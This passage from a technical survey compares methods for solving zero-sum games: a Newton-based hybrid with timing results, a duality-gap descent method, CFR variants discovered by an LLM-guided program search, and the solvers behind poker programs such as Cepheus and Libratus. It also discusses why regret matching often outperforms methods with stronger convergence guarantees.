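First-order methods converge linearly at best, whereas Newton's method can roughly double the number of correct digits per step once it is close to a solution. In December 2025, Yang and colleagues applied Newton's method directly to matrix games.

Newton's method solves equations, so the first task is to write the equilibrium condition as one. Let g be the gradient map, γ > 0 a step size, w any vector, and p the point of the strategy sets closest to w. The method looks for a zero of

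R(w) = p − (I + γg)⁻¹(2p − w).

If R(w) = 0, then w = p − γg(p), so a gradient step from p gives w, and projecting w gives p again. This means neither player can improve, so p is an equilibrium.

The projection onto a simplex is linear as long as the same actions have positive probability, so R is piecewise linear. Each Newton step solves the linear system for the current piece. A small damping term, proportional to the length of R(w), keeps the system solvable. Close to a solution, the error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error.

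Far from equilibrium, the current piece may use the wrong actions, and Newton steps are unreliable. The hybrid method therefore runs PRM+ until the gap falls below a threshold, converts the resulting pair p into w = p − γg(p), and switches to Newton steps. Yang and colleagues timed it on ten 400 by 800 games with uniform random payoffs. The table gives average times in seconds. PRM+ used alternating updates and stopped after 500,000 iterations.

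| Target gap | PRM+, last iterate | PRM+, average with weights t² | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.090 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.059 | 0.030 | 0.385 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.85 | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 21.7 | 6.42 | 4.29 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | not reached | 22.0 | 4.31 |
| 10⁻¹² | not reached | not reached | 4.32 |

PRM+ with a weighted average was 12 times faster than the hybrid to reach 10⁻⁶, but the hybrid was 5 times faster to reach 10⁻¹⁰. With normally distributed payoffs, the two methods took almost the same time to reach 10⁻⁸, and the hybrid was about 4 times faster to reach 10⁻¹⁰. The weighted average also beat the last iterate on these random matrices, whereas Zhang and colleagues often found the opposite on their games.

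The choice of games favours the hybrid. Yang and colleagues also tried Kuhn poker and three families of security games, but the last iterate of PRM+ reached high precision so quickly there that a second-order method could improve little on it. Their timing tables omit linear programming solvers, the obvious competitor at a precision of 10⁻¹⁰.

Newton steps also require much more computation in larger games. Each step solves a linear system, which has 1,200 unknowns in a 400-by-800 game and 20,000 in a game with 10,000 actions per player. Solving the larger system by ordinary elimination takes about 5 × 10¹² operations, more than 10,000 times as many as one matvec with a dense payoff matrix of that game's size.

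Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Descent-based method on the Duality Gap for solving zero-sum games*, use the fact that the duality gap is a convex function of the two strategies. At each step, their method solves a linear program to find the direction that reduces the gap fastest, then moves in that direction. The linear program covers only the actions that are currently best replies or nearly so. In their experiments on games with up to thousands of actions per player, the method ran about as fast as optimistic gradient descent-ascent, and often faster.

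### CFR variants from a program search

CFR has many possible discounts, weights and predictions, which makes it a natural target for automated search. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from CFR+ and could change how the program accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. AlphaEvolve scored each version by its exploitability after 1,000 iterations on four training games.

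The winning program had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 test and training games, compared with seven variants that people had designed. It was also complicated, so Li and colleagues removed its parts one at a time to see which ones mattered. Their simplified version, WOP-CFR, makes three changes to CFR:

1. In round t, it multiplies positive old regrets by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) and negative ones by t^(−0.1)/(t^(−0.1) + 1).
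2. It adds the latest regrets once more as a prediction, with a factor that shrinks over time, and raises the positive results to the power 1.5 before rescaling them to probabilities.
3. It ignores the first 500 rounds in the average and gives later rounds weight t².

The factor for positive regrets is already 0.97 in round 10. The factor for negative regrets falls from 1/2 in round 1 to about 1/3 in round 1,000, so an action's bad results fade within a few rounds. Regret matching+ has a similar effect because it erases negative regrets immediately.

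On the games outside the training set, removing the 500-round delay from the original program typically raised exploitability by a factor of 100. Removing the discounts raised it by a factor of about 12, and removing the prediction raised it by a factor of 8. WOP-CFR was typically 1.3 times less exploitable than the original program on these games but 6 times more exploitable on the training games, which suggests that the original's extra parts were fitted to the training games.

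The most valuable change, a 500-round delay before averaging starts, may also be tuned to the benchmark's 1,000-round runs, where it has much the same effect as averaging the last half. In a run of a million rounds the delay would hardly matter, and in a run of 400 rounds the program would have no average at all. Li and colleagues report a single run of the search and have no convergence proof for the resulting program. Their games had fewer than 350,000 information sets, and some had three or four players, where CFR does not generally converge to an equilibrium.

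### The solvers behind poker programs

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues) described limit hold'em as "essentially weakly solved" after a 2015 run of CFR+. Weakly solved means the program can play optimally from the start of the game, and "essentially" allows for a small remaining error, here an exploitability of 0.986 mbb per game. The game has about 10¹³ decision points after equivalent hands are merged. The program, Cepheus, ran on 4,800 processors for 68 days, or about 900 processor-years. Compression reduced the storage needed for its regrets and strategies from 262 tebibytes to 10.9, or about one byte per decision point.

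No-limit hold'em, in which players choose their bet sizes, has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to store. A program must solve smaller versions of the game instead.

| Program | Game | Algorithm | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cepheus | limit | CFR+ | 0.986 mbb |
| DeepStack | no-limit | CFR+ on subgames during play | no exact value |
| Libratus | no-limit | sampled CFR in advance, CFR+ on subgames during play | no exact value |

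Before its match, Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified version of the whole game. During play, it solved the current subgame again in more detail. In the river endgames that Kroer and colleagues used, the first player could check, fold or choose among seven bets, from a quarter of the pot to all remaining chips, and the program distinguished every hand. A gap of 1 mbb in such an endgame measures how well CFR+ solved this version, but it does not limit the loss against an opponent who bets other amounts or exploits errors from earlier rounds.

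DeepStack and Libratus beat professional players using CFR, but their success also depended on how they simplified the game and chose the subgames, so it is not evidence that CFR beats other solvers. The endgame experiment with the excessive gap technique is a better test of the solver. In that experiment, a first-order method with long steps came within a factor of about two of CFR+.

### Why methods with weaker guarantees often win

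Benchmark games are easier than the worst case. Every CFR variant in the endgame experiment converged much faster than its bound. On the smallest liar's dice game of Li and Huang, nine of twelve methods reached an exploitability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ within 10,000 rounds. Some games are hard, but a short test may not show it. On the 3-by-3 game that is hard for PRM+, convergence slowed only after about 10,000 rounds, ten times the length of the runs in the program search. Easy games explain why CFR converges faster than its own bound, but not why it beats methods with better bounds on the same games.

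Step size explains more of that difference. The steps in a convergence proof have to be safe for every matrix with the same norm, and most matrices allow longer ones. On the smaller poker endgame, longer steps reduced the excessive gap technique's iteration count from about 3,000 to 400, with the game and the smoothing function unchanged. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations. When its regrets are small, regret matching takes long steps without any check.

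In games played in turns, a gradient method with the same step size everywhere learns slowly at rarely reached decision points, where the counterfactual payoffs are tiny. Regret matching avoids this because it is scale invariant. Darshan Chakrabarti and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this property accounts for its success, and Zhang and colleagues see support in the results of AdOGD, which is also scale invariant at each decision point. But unlike ordinary optimistic gradient descent, AdOGD uses a step size that both varies across decision points and adapts over time. The experiment had no fixed-step version for comparison, so it does not show which difference matters more.

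The geometry of the update may also affect performance. Nan and colleagues note that alternating gradient descent-ascent often performs better in practice than methods with entropy, and that regret matching is closer to gradient descent than to multiplicative weights. The excessive gap technique in the endgame experiment used dilated entropy, which may partly explain why it performed worse.

Finally, CFR has had more attention than first-order methods. By 2018, researchers had been improving its variants for over a decade. Kroer and colleagues, by contrast, had done little tuning of the excessive gap technique, and they thought first-order methods might still become faster than CFR+. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the older 1/T methods as performing worse than regret matching on larger games.
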